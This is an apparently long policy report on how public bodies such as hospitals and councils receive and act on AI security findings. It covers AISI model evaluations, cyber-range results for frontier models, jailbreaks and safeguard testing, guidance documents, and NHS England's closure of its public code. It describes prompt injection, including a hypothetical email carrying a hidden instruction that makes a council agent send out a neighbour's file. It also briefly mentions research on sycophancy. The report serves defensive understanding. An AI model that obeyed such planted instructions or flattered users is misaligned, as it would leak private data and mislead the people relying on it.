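AISI's staff test how useful a model would be to a hacker by giving it security puzzles or a simulated company network to break into, and recording how far it gets. They also test safeguards, which are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with crime. A jailbreak is a way round these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak works for almost any forbidden request.

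The institute's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* summarised two years of such tests in December 2025. UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025) reported that the testers had found a way past the safeguards of every system they tried, although finding a universal jailbreak had begun to take hours instead of minutes. The readers who can act on these findings are the companies that build the models. In the UK Government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, Narayan said the institute works with developers to find and fix weaknesses before many people use the systems.

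Between February 2024 and late October 2026, AISI listed nearly a hundred posts on its blog. Some cover tests of individual models, including Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Others describe free software for running tests, research grants, or agreements with companies and other governments. None of the titles mentions hospitals or councils.

Ministers get advice more directly. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), the institute's directors wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Burnham quoted the letter to a committee of MPs. He then called for an international agreement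 on keeping AI under human control and asked AI companies to be open about the risks, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). A hospital's chief executive, who can't negotiate with AI companies and other governments as a prime minister can, would find little in the letter to act on.

### Does it advise hospitals?

Raconteur, a business magazine, told companies buying AI that AISI does not assess how a model would affect a particular organisation and gives no guidance on deploying one safely. AISI's pages mostly support this. Its list of activities includes no advice service for public bodies. In July 2026 it published an account of using AI to find mistakes in its own cloud systems, and it sent readers who wanted advice on doing the same to a list of questions from the NCSC.

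Raconteur wrote that AISI could give models a "trusted vendor" stamp, but AISI's founding paper had ruled this out. A procurement manager who hears that AISI has tested a model should not take this as approval, because the testers may have found the model easy to jailbreak.

The institute does help some parts of government directly. DSIT's founding paper suggested that the institute might give "relevant parts" of government technical support in understanding AI systems. One example is GOV.UK Chat, a chatbot that helps people find information on the government's website. According to the Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), the team strengthened its filters after early tests and worked with the institute's staff on defences against common attacks. The team still admitted that it could not entirely prevent malicious use, and that no model of this kind is immune to jailbreaks.

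In 2026 specialists from AISI and the NCSC also joined weekly sessions, led by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, in which departments used frontier models to search the government's public code for flaws (UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab*). Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* reported more than 400 flaws across nine departments, and iTnews' *UK says AI trial found more than 1300 security flaws* (2026) later reported more than 1,300 across 18. Departments can turn this research into ordinary repairs because each flaw is in a known piece of code that they can correct.

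Peter Wallich, who used to manage AI risk at the institute, told GovInsider (*Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*) that a training course he and a colleague developed there had reached more than 400 civil servants. That is fewer than one in a thousand of the roughly half a million people in the civil service. Most hospital and council staff are not civil servants.

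All this help went to people near the centre of government. When the institute advised on GOV.UK Chat, it and the Government Digital Service belonged to the same department, which probably made the help easier to arrange. A council building a chatbot for housing questions would face the same attacks but have no such colleagues. The reorganisation of July 2026 could help or hinder, because the UK government made the Cabinet Office responsible for both the institute and AI adoption in the public sector, but not for the Government Digital Service, which writes most of the guidance.

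Like the NCSC, the institute is too small to advise every public body, and few others can do its testing. Some of its findings would still be useful to hospitals. In April 2026 AISI published "Ask Don't Tell", a post on its research into sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to tell users what they want to hear. The research found that the wording of a request affects how sycophantic the answer is. A doctor who types "I think this rash is viral" may therefore get a less independent answer than one who asks what could cause the rash. A hospital could add this to its staff instructions, but someone there would first have to read the institute's blog.

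### America and Japan divide the work in much the same way

CAISI, the American counterpart, also focuses on testing models. In 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, on 285 hacking challenges. It judged the model about eight months behind the best closed models, which only their makers can run, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). CAISI and AISI then tested another Chinese model, Kimi K3, together.

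The eight-month gap helps officials estimate how soon criminals will have today's best hacking abilities in models that no company can switch off. It doesn't help a county hospital decide whether to let DeepSeek summarise patients' notes, because the hospital would need to know how often the model leaves out an allergy or invents a diagnosis.

American departments get their instructions on using AI from the Office of Management and Budget instead. In April 2025 it gave them a year to apply minimum safeguards to "high-impact" AI, such as tools that influence medical care or access to benefits, and told them to stop using any that did not comply. Like CISA's directives, these instructions set a deadline but do not bind state governments or county hospitals. They cover how a department uses AI, regardless of what CAISI has found about the underlying model.

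Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 within the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a government body. The institute has published guides, mainly for companies that develop and supply AI systems, on evaluating those systems and attacking them to find weaknesses. Japanese ministries got their guideline on buying and using generative AI from the Digital Agency in May 2025.

### Britain's two main documents

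*How do we test and assure AI in Government?* (2025), a post on the blog of the former Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), says the question in its title is one of those officials hear most often. The nearest thing to a general answer is the *AI Playbook for the UK Government*, which the Government Digital Service published in February 2025 for departments and other public sector organisations. It expanded an earlier framework that covered only generative AI, the kind that produces text or images.

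The Playbook's ten principles include knowing what AI can't do, using it lawfully and securely, keeping meaningful human control at the right stages, and involving commercial colleagues from the start. It also explains threats such as prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions into text that an AI system will read, so that the system follows the attacker instead of its owner. Officials moved the detail on building systems into online courses and the Government Digital Service's *AI Insights* articles.

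Principles this general will still apply after many generations of models, but each organisation has to decide what they mean in practice. "Meaningful human control", for example, could mean that a doctor reads every AI-written discharge letter or that somebody checks one in fifty.

In January 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a voluntary Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, with an implementation guide. The code's 13 principles cover AI systems from design to disposal, and each provision specifies who should act. The main roles are the developer, the system operator and the data custodian, who controls the data that the system uses. A hospital that builds an AI model into its own systems counts as an operator. The implementation guide applies the provisions to four example systems, including a chatbot and a fraud detector. The core provisions,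 which use "shall", are mandatory only for organisations that want to claim they follow the code.

DSIT wrote the code partly to start an international standard, and ETSI, a European standards body, developed it into EN 304 223. The standard may matter more to a small council than the code. The council's staff may be unable to judge a supplier's AI security, but they can require the standard in the contract, and the supplier then has to show that it complies.

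AISI is also working on technical standards. Narayan said in October that it would take a "significant role" in shaping them, and AISI published its first views on best practice the same day. Those views concern companies developing frontier models, so a council would benefit only indirectly.

### Ireland's seven principles

Irish public bodies told their national cyber security agency, NCSC-IE, that security concerns were one of the main barriers to their use of AI, and asked for practical help. NCSC-IE responded in 2026 with *Securing AI Adoption in the Public Sector*. It adapts the ETSI standard, which is based on the British code, and reduces the 13 principles to seven.

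Each principle comes with questions for the organisation to answer, more than 70 in all. For example, they cover whether it keeps a record of its AI models, data and prompts, whether a trained person has the authority to override the system, and whether the supplier has disclosed which company's model it uses. Another is whether the organisation has a process for documenting flaws that nobody can patch, telling people about them and reducing the risk in other ways.

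NCSC-IE also works through two examples. In the first, a department gives its roughly 500 staff an AI assistant that runs in a web browser and cannot access mailboxes or shared files. Staff take a course before they can log in, and a small group tries the assistant for four weeks before everyone else gets it. Somebody checks each month that an update has not turned back on the setting that lets the supplier train its models on the department's material.

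In the second, a department that handles several hundred thousand enquiries a year builds its own chatbot. The public version can draw only on information already cleared for release, and it sits in a separate part of the network so that an attacker who breaks into it can't reach the internal version. Neither version decides whether anyone is entitled to a benefit.

The examples are much easier to act on than the principles because they show what a reasonable organisation would do on a particular day. But both examples are about departments, and the second department has its own engineering team and a specialist contractor. NCSC-IE wanted smaller bodies to be able to use the guidelines, and an example about a small council or a hospital would have helped those bodies more.

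Some of the advice is also hard to follow. Documents from outside can contain prompt injections in hidden text, so the first department tells staff to upload only documents they have inspected in full. Few officials would know how to check a 60-page PDF for hidden text, and those who did would lose much of the time the assistant was meant to save. Software that strips out hidden text before the assistant reads the file would be a better defence.

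NCSC-IE also asks organisations to read its AI risk assessment before using its guidelines, and to apply the guidelines within a wider security framework and alongside the Irish government's general guidelines on AI, which have their own decision tool and planning form. A large department can give this work to a team, but in a small body the person who does it probably also handles the weekly security advisories.

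The guidelines are advisory, and NCSC-IE doesn't ask anyone to report back.

### Guidance on AI agents

An AI agent can plan a task and carry it out itself, for example by reading an email, looking up a record and sending a reply, whereas an ordinary chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services* describes agents as reasoning, deciding and acting without human intervention.

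On 1 May 2026 agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance on adopting AI agents carefully. It is for organisations that design, develop, deploy or operate agents, according to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026). That includes both a hospital that buys an agent to manage appointments and the company that built the agent, though the two need very different advice. ASD's ACSC (2024) and foreign partners published an earlier paper on using AI securely, also for a wide audience, from small businesses to government.

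CISA (2026) announced the guidance on agents by email to subscribers to its cyber security advisories, so technicians who already get the alerts get the guidance too. However, the person who decides to buy an agent may be a clinic manager or a head of finance who has never subscribed. Security staff would have to pass the guidance on before the purchase, and they may not know that anybody is planning one.

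### An alert and an evaluation compared

The table compares an NHS alert of the most serious kind with one of AISI's evaluations and the Irish guidelines.

| | NHS high severity alert | AISI evaluation of a model | Irish guidelines on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | Account holders at every trust | Ministers, officials, AI companies and researchers | IT and security chiefs and senior managers in public bodies |
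| Action asked | Decide whether it applies, then patch or protect the system | None from public bodies | Work through more than 70 questions, in proportion to the risk |
| Deadline | 48 hours to acknowledge, 14 days to finish | None | None |
| Reply required | Yes, with progress updates | No | No |
| Who checks | NHS England contacts trusts that are late | Nobody | The organisation itself |

An evaluation covers only the first of the five steps from warning to protection, and nobody is responsible for taking it through the other four. The guidelines do better because they reach the right kind of reader and include actions to take. But outsiders cannot tell an organisation that ignores them from one that has answered every question.

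Institutes and agencies could choose to fill some of the gaps in the table. For example, NHS England could require a reply to an AI warning through the service it already runs. Writing the instruction is harder, because it is often unclear what it should say.

### Often there is nothing to install

A patch corrects particular lines of code, but a language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that its developers set by training it on examples. They usually can't find the few numbers that make a jailbreak work. They can train the model further, add filters that block suspicious requests, or close the accounts of people who abuse it. These measures make attacks slower and rarer but don't rule them out.

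Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that the main obstacle is that researchers have no safe and reliable way to report what they find. Better reporting would therefore help, although attackers can still look for other methods after one is blocked. The NCSC and AISI have backed programmes that pay people for reporting ways round a model's safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*.

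Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*. They found that 36% offered no channel for reporting a flaw, and only 18% explicitly mentioned risks particular to AI. If hospital staff discover that an AI tool reveals other patients' details, they may therefore have no obvious place to report it, and other hospitals using the tool may never find out.

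When a company runs a model on its own servers, it also installs the fixes, so one repair protects every customer and the hospital doesn't have to do anything. This avoids most of the delays in patching. But the hospital can't choose when the model changes, and a model that summarised clinic letters well may do so differently afterwards. NCSC-IE therefore asks organisations to retest a system whenever the model changes. If a public body runs its own copy of a downloadable model, that copy stays the same, flaws included, until somebody replaces it.

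Public bodies can also find it difficult to tell whether a finding applies to the tools they use. An evaluation names a model, while a hospital's inventory, if it lists AI tools, names the product it bought. A supplier may not say which model its transcription service uses, or may switch to another. Technicians had the same trouble with Telerik, a component built into websites that other people had made.

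Many evaluations don't concern a public body's own AI tools. If AISI finds that a new model is better at breaking into networks, a hospital is at risk even if it uses no AI, because attackers may use the model against it. The remedy is to do ordinary security work sooner. New Zealand's cyber agency, NCSC-NZ, drew this conclusion in *Frontier AI*, which recommends that organisations check that their existing controls are still adequate and that they can detect and contain an intruder.

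### The danger depends on the job

A NetScaler patch is right for almost every NetScaler owner, but the same weakness in an AI model can be trivial in one organisation and serious in another. Wallich, the former AISI official, said an AI system is dangerous when it has access to sensitive data, takes in material that outsiders could have tampered with, and can act on other systems.

Anybody can type into the Irish department's public chatbot, but it holds no secrets and can't change anything, so a successful attack might produce an embarrassing screenshot. If a council put the same model into an agent that reads tenants' emails, looks up their files and sends replies, a tenant, or somebody pretending to be one, could hide an instruction in an email telling the agent to send back a neighbour's file. If AISI published a finding about the model's weakness to hidden instructions, the department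 could reasonably ignore it, but the council should act that day.

An alert could still give both of them a clear instruction by describing how the AI tool is set up instead of which model it uses. It might ask every body to list the AI tools that meet all three conditions, and to remove one of the conditions from each within two weeks. The council could have a member of staff approve each message before it goes out, or limit the agent to the file of the tenant who wrote. Neither measure requires a patch or knowledge of which model the tool uses. Officials could ask for a reply and follow up with bodies that don't send one, as they do with other alerts.

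Such an alert would have drawbacks that a patch does not. If a council bought the agent to save staff from answering routine emails, approving every reply would use up much of the time saved, and managers would be tempted to treat approval as a formality. The list would also omit any AI tools that staff use without approval. In its first example, NCSC-IE asks organisations to look for these tools every month, but that requires monitoring software and someone to read the results.

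## What happened when AI findings became urgent in 2026?

On 7 April 2026 the American company Anthropic announced an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview, and on 13 April Britain's AI Security Institute published its tests of the model's hacking abilities. Until then the institute's work had mattered mainly to ministers, researchers and AI companies. This time two ministers, a regulator, the NCSC and NHS England responded within three weeks. NHS England responded by hiding its own source code, a step the institute had not advised.

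### What the testers found

The AI Security Institute first tested Mythos on its security puzzles, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from its target. No model could complete the expert-level puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos succeeded 73% of the time, according to the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

The testers also ran the model on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over involves 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos completed all 32 steps in three of its ten attempts and averaged 22. No earlier model had finished, and the next best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps.

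Because there were only ten attempts, the three successes are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the rate is 30%, an attacker who makes five independent attempts has about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83).

In a real network, the failed attempts might alert somebody, but the simulation had no defenders and did not penalise the model for actions that would normally trigger an alarm. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable" company systems once it had access to the network, but the institute could not say whether the model would beat good defences. The Record quoted Ciaran Martin, a former head of the NCSC, who compared Mythos to a football striker who scores freely against teams with no goalkeeper. Mythos also failed a simulated attack on industrial equipment. It got stuck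 in the ordinary office systems, so the test showed little about how it would handle the equipment.

The limits on the finding are less reassuring for public bodies than for banks. A council with a few unpatched servers and nobody reading its antivirus warnings has a weakly defended network. The institute's advice was standard and did not concern source code. It told organisations to install updates regularly, control access, configure systems securely and keep thorough logs, and referred them to the NCSC's Cyber Essentials scheme.

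### Ministers, Ofcom and the "patch wave"

On 15 April the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, and the security minister, Dan Jarvis, wrote an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They called Mythos "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model the institute had assessed before. They also reported the institute's estimate that the capabilities of frontier models were doubling every four months instead of every eight, which is an eightfold increase over a year instead of about 2.8-fold. The ministers did not explain what quantity was doubling, so a company director could not have based a plan on the estimate.

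They asked business leaders to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain Cyber Essentials certification, and follow NCSC advice, including by joining its Early Warning service. They said these were the same measures that protect against traditional attacks. The letter mentioned the NHS only as one of the services that the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would protect. It may still have helped hospitals indirectly, because its advice applied to the companies that run their laboratories and networks.

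Six days later Ofcom, the communications regulator, wrote to the operators of essential services that it supervises. *Cyber Security implications of Frontier AI* (Black, 2026) described Mythos as "incrementally more capable" at exploiting vulnerabilities than earlier models. Ministers had just told businesses that the difference was substantial. Both descriptions have some basis in the institute's evaluation, which reported "continued improvement" on the puzzles and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. But a finance director who read only Ofcom's letter would have had less reason to spend money than one who read only the ministers' letter.

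Ofcom's letter was much firmer than the ministers' about next steps. Natalie Black, the Ofcom director who signed it, told operators to assess the risks from frontier models and act on them in line with their existing legal duties. She expected them to follow relevant NCSC advice and said Ofcom would be in touch to check on their progress. Within eight days, a test result had led to something close to an instruction. The letter went to companies in Ofcom's sector, and hospitals have a different regulator.

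On Friday 1 May the NCSC published advice for everybody, *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* (2026). In it, chief technology officer Ollie Whitehouse explained that organisations build up "technical debt", a backlog of technical problems, by putting short-term gains ahead of resilient products. Skilled people using AI could now exploit that backlog quickly and on a large scale. Whitehouse expected a "forced correction" across all types of software, as Computer Weekly reported, and urged organisations to prepare for a rush of updates.

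The wave was partly good news. At the time, Anthropic and OpenAI were keeping their best hacking models from the public while software makers used them to find and fix flaws in their own products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. If a maker finds a flaw first, criminals can't use it by surprise. But somebody still has to install each patch, and attackers can compare the new version of a program with the old one to see what the maker changed.

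Suppose a hospital's technicians can test and install 20 patches a month, but 30 arrive (the figures are invented). After half a year, 60 patches are waiting, or three months' work. Even if the technicians are told to hurry, the backlog will keep growing until the hospital hires people, tests less, or decides which patches can wait.

### What hospitals and councils heard

The most direct message to hospital leaders came in June, when Tom Wechsler, NHS England's group director for cyber security, wrote to the chairs and chief executives of every trust. He attributed the growing threat to "geopolitical events and technology developments" and did not mention AI, Mythos or a patch wave. The letter set out the toolkit's requirements and strongly recommended that each trust formally appoint an executive responsible for cyber security. It also recommended that trusts rehearse for disruption lasting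 months and give their boards an annual report on recovery plans for critical systems, with evidence that the plans had been tested.

Leaving AI out of Wechsler's letter was defensible. The institute had recommended ordinary security work, and a trust that does everything in the letter will have done most of that work. A board that reads about a frightening new model may also ask for a briefing on it when it should be asking about backups. But AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and an attack that uses it, and the toolkit lets each trust set its own time limits for fixing flaws. A board that had read only the letter had no particular reason to shorten those limits.

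An NHS England risk assessment published on 4 June put the threat of cyber attack at the highest possible level, describing attacks as "frequent" and their potential impact as "catastrophic", according to MiP's *NHS job cuts a risk to cybersecurity*. Sir Jim Mackey, the chief executive, told NHS England's board that the risk had changed "really dramatically". Mark Bailie, a non-executive director, warned that the release of models like Mythos would "materially increase" the risk of attacks on the NHS. The board also noted a potential freeze on AI innovation, according to HTN's *NHSE board places cyber at higher risk* (2026).

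In March, before Mythos appeared, Bailie told the board that voluntary redundancies at NHS England and the regional boards that plan care were a "material and currently unmitigated risk" to cyber security. The committee Bailie chairs reported that the upheaval was drawing scarce specialists away from security work. MiP, a managers' union, has an interest in opposing the cuts, but the warning came from NHS England's own committee. NHS England responded to the increased risk by prioritising bids for cyber security funding, auditing vulnerable assets and planning a large exercise for July, but these measures do not replace technicians who have taken redundancy.

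Councils had the NCSC's public advice and could choose to attend a briefing. The Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government's listing, *NCSC: AI briefing for local government*, describes a session on how attackers use AI, how AI can strengthen defences, and how to adopt it safely. Unlike an alert, a talk lets a council's technicians ask questions.

On 9 June UK ministers also published *The changing cyber threat profile and potential impact on local councils* (2026), a study of the cyber threats that councils face. It drew on desk research and direct contact with councils, so it was closer to their circumstances than a letter to business leaders. However, the research was finished before the Government Cyber Action Plan came out in January, and nobody outside Anthropic had much reason to know about Mythos until three months after that. The study was therefore already out of date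 on the development that had made the subject urgent.

### NHS England closes its code

Source code is the text that programmers write to make software work. NHS England's programmers kept much of theirs in public repositories, which are online folders that store a program's code and its history of changes. Other organisations could reuse the code, and outsiders could point out mistakes. British government policy had favoured publishing code for years because the public had paid for it.

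On 29 April, two days before the NCSC's patch-wave advice, NHS England sent its staff a note known as SDLC-8. Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026) quotes its central rule, that "all source code repositories must be private by default" from 11 May. A repository could stay public only if there was an "explicit and exceptional need" and NHS England's Engineering Board had approved it. Teams that wanted an exemption had to say so by the end of 6 May, four working days after the note went out.

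The note gave two main reasons for the rule. Public repositories made it more likely that NHS England would unintentionally disclose code, design decisions and configuration details, and AI models such as Mythos could now take in and reason about large amounts of code. The rule was a "red line" that would apply while NHS England assessed the effect of these changes. A spokesperson told Digital Health News that the organisation was "temporarily restricting access to some NHS England source code" and would still publish code where there was a clear need.

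NHS England may have been reacting to known weaknesses as well as to a general fear. HSJ's *NHSE locks down 'open source' code over Mythos AI fears* reported that researchers had found Mythos could expose "pretty severe" vulnerabilities in commonly used software. According to OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026), an article by two guest writers for an open source security industry group, NHS England closed its repositories after receiving reports of flaws through Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic gave a limited number of organisations access to Mythos for defensive work.

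Mythos may have hastened NHS England's move away from open source, which had already begun. In December 2025 NHS England removed its open source policy web pages and described this as routine tidying. A source told Digital Health News that the reasons were security concerns and a belief that the organisation lacked the capacity to maintain open source software (*NHS England quietly removes open source policy web pages*).

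NHS England issued its order 16 days after the institute's evaluation, and the order took effect 12 days later. Hospitals rarely act on a finding that quickly. NHS England could do so because it owned the repositories and needed no supplier, ward manager or sector body to agree. Making a repository private also takes a programmer a few clicks, while fixing a flaw may take weeks, and that ease may have been part of the appeal of closing the code.

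### The case against the closure

Terence Eden, a former head of open technology at NHSX, which used to lead NHS digital policy, published the note on the blog shkspr.mobi. He pointed out that neither the AI Security Institute nor the NCSC had recommended closing code. The institute's evaluation supports this, since its advice was to patch, control access, configure systems properly and keep logs.

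Eden argued that most of the repositories held data sets, internal tools, guidance and page designs, which could not realistically lead to a security incident. Outsiders had already copied the rest, and AI tools could examine finished programs and probe live websites without seeing the source code. Eden also cited the NHS's Covid contact tracing app. NHSX published its code as soon as the public could download the app, and no security incident resulted. This argument is weaker than the others, because few NHS programs get as much care as that app did, and nobody then had a model like Mythos to attack it with.

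Some experts objected, but Saif Abed, who runs a health care security consultancy, told Digital Health News that the closure was a "sensible temporary step". He wanted NHS England to follow it with a published assessment of the threat and a funded plan for dealing with it.

Much of the dispute is about how useful old copies of the code are to attackers. On the day NHS England closes a repository, an attacker's copy matches the running system, so the closure hides almost nothing. As programmers change the software, the copy becomes less accurate and the closure hides more. A short closure therefore protects very little, while a long one protects more but prevents outside scrutiny and reuse for longer, which makes it hard to defend the step as temporary. A short closure is more useful when a program has a known flaw, because programmers often work on the fix in private for a few days so that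 attackers can't read it before it reaches the live system. That would justify closing particular repositories until they are repaired, which is much narrower than the rule in the note.

### The Government Digital Service replies

On 14 May, three days after the deadline, the Government Digital Service and DSIT published guidance on the same question, *AI, open code and vulnerability risk in the public sector*. It mentioned recent reports of organisations restricting access to repositories, without naming NHS England, and described how quickly leaders may "reach for blanket closure in response to uncertainty".

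The officials accepted part of NHS England's case. They wrote that publishing code does not create weaknesses but can "modestly reduce attacker uncertainty and speed up analysis". AI may increase this effect, which matters most where maintenance is weak and fixes are slow. They judged that the advantage was usually small compared with that of finding an unfixed flaw in a live system, which an attacker can do without the code. They gave no figure for either advantage, so "modestly" is their judgement.

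The two organisations also disagreed about whether teams had to justify keeping code open or closing it. Under NHS England's rule, a team that published page designs had to show an exceptional need to keep them public. The Government Digital Service kept openness as the default and required anyone who wanted to close code to write a short threat model, stating who the attacker was, what publication added, and how harm could realistically follow. Exceptions had to be narrow, time-limited and periodically re-approved. A team could write a convincing threat model for a fraud detection program, but not for most page designs.

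The guidance was stricter than NHS England's note about everything else. Every public repository, and the system it belongs to, needed:

- a named owner and a maintenance plan
- a monitored route for outsiders to report flaws
- automatic scanning for vulnerabilities and for passwords left in the code
- agreed deadlines for fixing serious flaws, with evidence that the team meets them
- a clear label and an archive if nobody maintains the code any more

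The officials described these as existing expectations. If a team could not meet them, its leaders had to provide the staff or retire the system. Making the code private was not an acceptable substitute. The officials also expected attackers to exploit flaws sooner after discovery, so they wanted teams to commit to patching deadlines whether their code was open or closed.

Defenders can use the same AI tools, the officials noted, as departments did in their joint searches of the government's public code.

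The guidance is persuasive as technical advice but less helpful to an organisation that can't afford to follow it. If NHS England lacked the people to maintain its open code, its engineers could not "staff the capability" on their own, and retiring a live health service system is rarely an option. The officials had no money to offer, and the organisation they were addressing was cutting its technology staff.

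They could not compel NHS England to comply either. Writing on shkspr.mobi, Eden welcomed the guidance and hoped that the Department of Health and Social Care would make NHS England comply, or that the Government Digital Service would get the power to veto such decisions. OpenSSF noted that the service's standards apply across government but are enforced inconsistently, and that NHS England has considerable operational independence.

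### Six months of a temporary measure

Eden counted nearly 200 repositories that NHS England had closed by mid-May, while OpenSSF found varying reports of the total, the highest being more than 850. An open letter against the closure had 74 signatures when Digital Health News first reported the story and more than 2,000 two weeks later.

On 23 November the Free Software Foundation Europe, a charity that campaigns for publicly funded code to be public, reported that the closures had continued. Näder (2026), in *Public code does not stay public by itself*, found no sign that NHS England had reversed its policy. At least 152 more repositories had disappeared from the accounts of four NHS-related organisations since the beginning of September, and roughly a third of those organisations' repositories had gone since May. The missing repositories included code and documentation for GP services,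 vaccination and screening, standards that let different systems exchange data, and the analysis behind published health statistics.

The count comes from a campaign group and covers repositories that are no longer at their old public address. Some may have moved or become obsolete, although it would be an odd coincidence for so many to do so while a closure order was in force. By the same count, about two-thirds were still public. NHS England may have granted many exemptions, or it may not have finished. Either way, code judged in May to be too risky to publish could have remained public until the autumn.

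Other public bodies bear some of the losses. A hospital's supplier that builds software to exchange records with GP systems may depend on the published standards, and statisticians can't check a health figure if they can't see how analysts calculated it. These losses are spread across many organisations that had no say in the decision. Any security benefit is hard to observe because nobody can count the attacks it prevented.

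NHS England's note had justified the rule by citing an assessment that was still under way. OpenSSF's writers complained in September that NHS England had published no threat model. Without one, outsiders cannot tell what assessment result would end the rule, and an NHS England engineer who wanted to reopen a repository would have little basis for arguing the case. The Government Digital Service had warned in May that closing repositories could become "a one-way door", because private code drifts away from the standard needed to publish it safely.

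### Hurrying has costs too

In November the NCSC's chief executive warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. The NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) said "tech on the cheap" had left organisations open to AI that finds and exploits old weaknesses, and called for urgent investment in resilience. This repeated the patch-wave argument with more emphasis on money.

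The same month showed what can go wrong when organisations do patch in a hurry. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, the bank JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* that the government and the companies had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyber attack had caused them. Microsoft said AI did not cause its outage.

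The US director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. That is one official's explanation of one outage, and it doesn't cover the other failures that week. But the NSA has far more technical staff than any hospital, so if hurried patching can bring down its systems, hospital managers have good reason to worry about downtime. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 had already shown how much damage a single bad update can do.

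The effects of the two pressures multiply. Suppose that one patch in 500 breaks something important and that a hospital installs 50 patches a month (again, invented figures). The hospital can expect a serious failure about every ten months. If AI triples the number of patches to 150 a month, it can expect one about every 14 weeks. If technicians also test less carefully to keep up, so that one patch in 250 breaks something important, it can expect one about every seven weeks.

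A hospital can avoid much of this by rushing patches only where the danger justifies it. CISA's June directive took that approach with American agencies. Technicians can also install an urgent patch on a few machines first and keep a tested way of going back to the old version. Clinical staff who have rehearsed working without computers will cope better with a failed patch or an attack.

### The tests of 1 December

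When the institute tested Mythos in April, its staff said their simulated networks were too easy to show what a model could do against good defences, and that they would build harder ones. On 1 December they published results from their hardest network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). The two OpenAI models in the title took over the network without human help in every run they completed. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had never managed it.

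The testers had hardened this network and had not planted a way to break in, so both models had to do original security research to succeed. The median cost of an attack by GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The institute said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for cyber capability.

The test was still easier than a real attack in some respects. The testers ran the models with their safeguards off, a set-up mistake gave the models more initial access than intended, and nobody was defending the network. The first two conditions make the result a poor guide to what an ordinary criminal with an OpenAI account could do today. They are less reassuring in the longer term, since criminals find ways round safeguards and often start with access from a stolen password.

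The absence of defenders has the clearest implications for hospitals and councils. Getting the basics right, as the institute advised in April, is still worthwhile because it keeps out cheaper and less capable attackers. But in December two models broke through a network where the testers had done that work and more. An organisation that can't count on keeping such an attacker out needs somebody to notice the break-in and act before it spreads. Staff at Ireland's health service and at the American agency with the GeoServer flaw failed to do this when their own software produced alerts. The NHS has a central operations centre that monitors for attacks around the clock. A small council with two technicians would probably have to find the money to buy that service from a supplier.

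## Do public bodies follow guidance on the AI tools they use?

Few people have checked whether public bodies follow guidance on the AI tools they use, and those who have mostly relied on what the organisations say about themselves. AI safety institutes write very little of this guidance. NHS England writes it for hospitals and GP practices in England, and the Office of Management and Budget writes it for US government departments. British councils have to piece theirs together from many sources.

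### Software that writes the doctor's notes

An ambient scribe is software that listens to a consultation, transcribes it and drafts the clinical note or a letter to the patient. Doctors like it because it cuts their paperwork. One GP told researchers that a scribe saved about an hour of administration, according to *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work*, a summary by the Royal College of General Practitioners.

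NHS England published the first version of its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* on 27 April 2025. The third version asks a hospital to appoint a clinical safety officer, assess the risks to patients and their data, connect the product to the patient record, make clinicians check every note, and audit the results. Trials must last no more than four months, and hospitals must not use them to get round the rules.

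Some of the guidance repeated existing legal requirements. The safety standard DCB0129 requires the manufacturer of a digital product to assess its clinical risks, and DCB0160 requires each organisation that uses the product to assess the risks in its own setting. If 50 trusts buy the same AI scribe, the manufacturer writes one safety case and each trust writes its own.

On 9 June 2025, six weeks after the guidance came out, NHS England's national chief clinical information officer wrote that some non-compliant AI scribes were "still being widely used in clinical practice". In the letter, extracts of which Sky News published, the official also warned that many suppliers approaching the NHS had not met basic governance standards. NHS bodies were told to "pause, reject or stop engagement" with such suppliers, according to HSJ's *NHSE orders trusts to halt 'safety risk' AI projects*.

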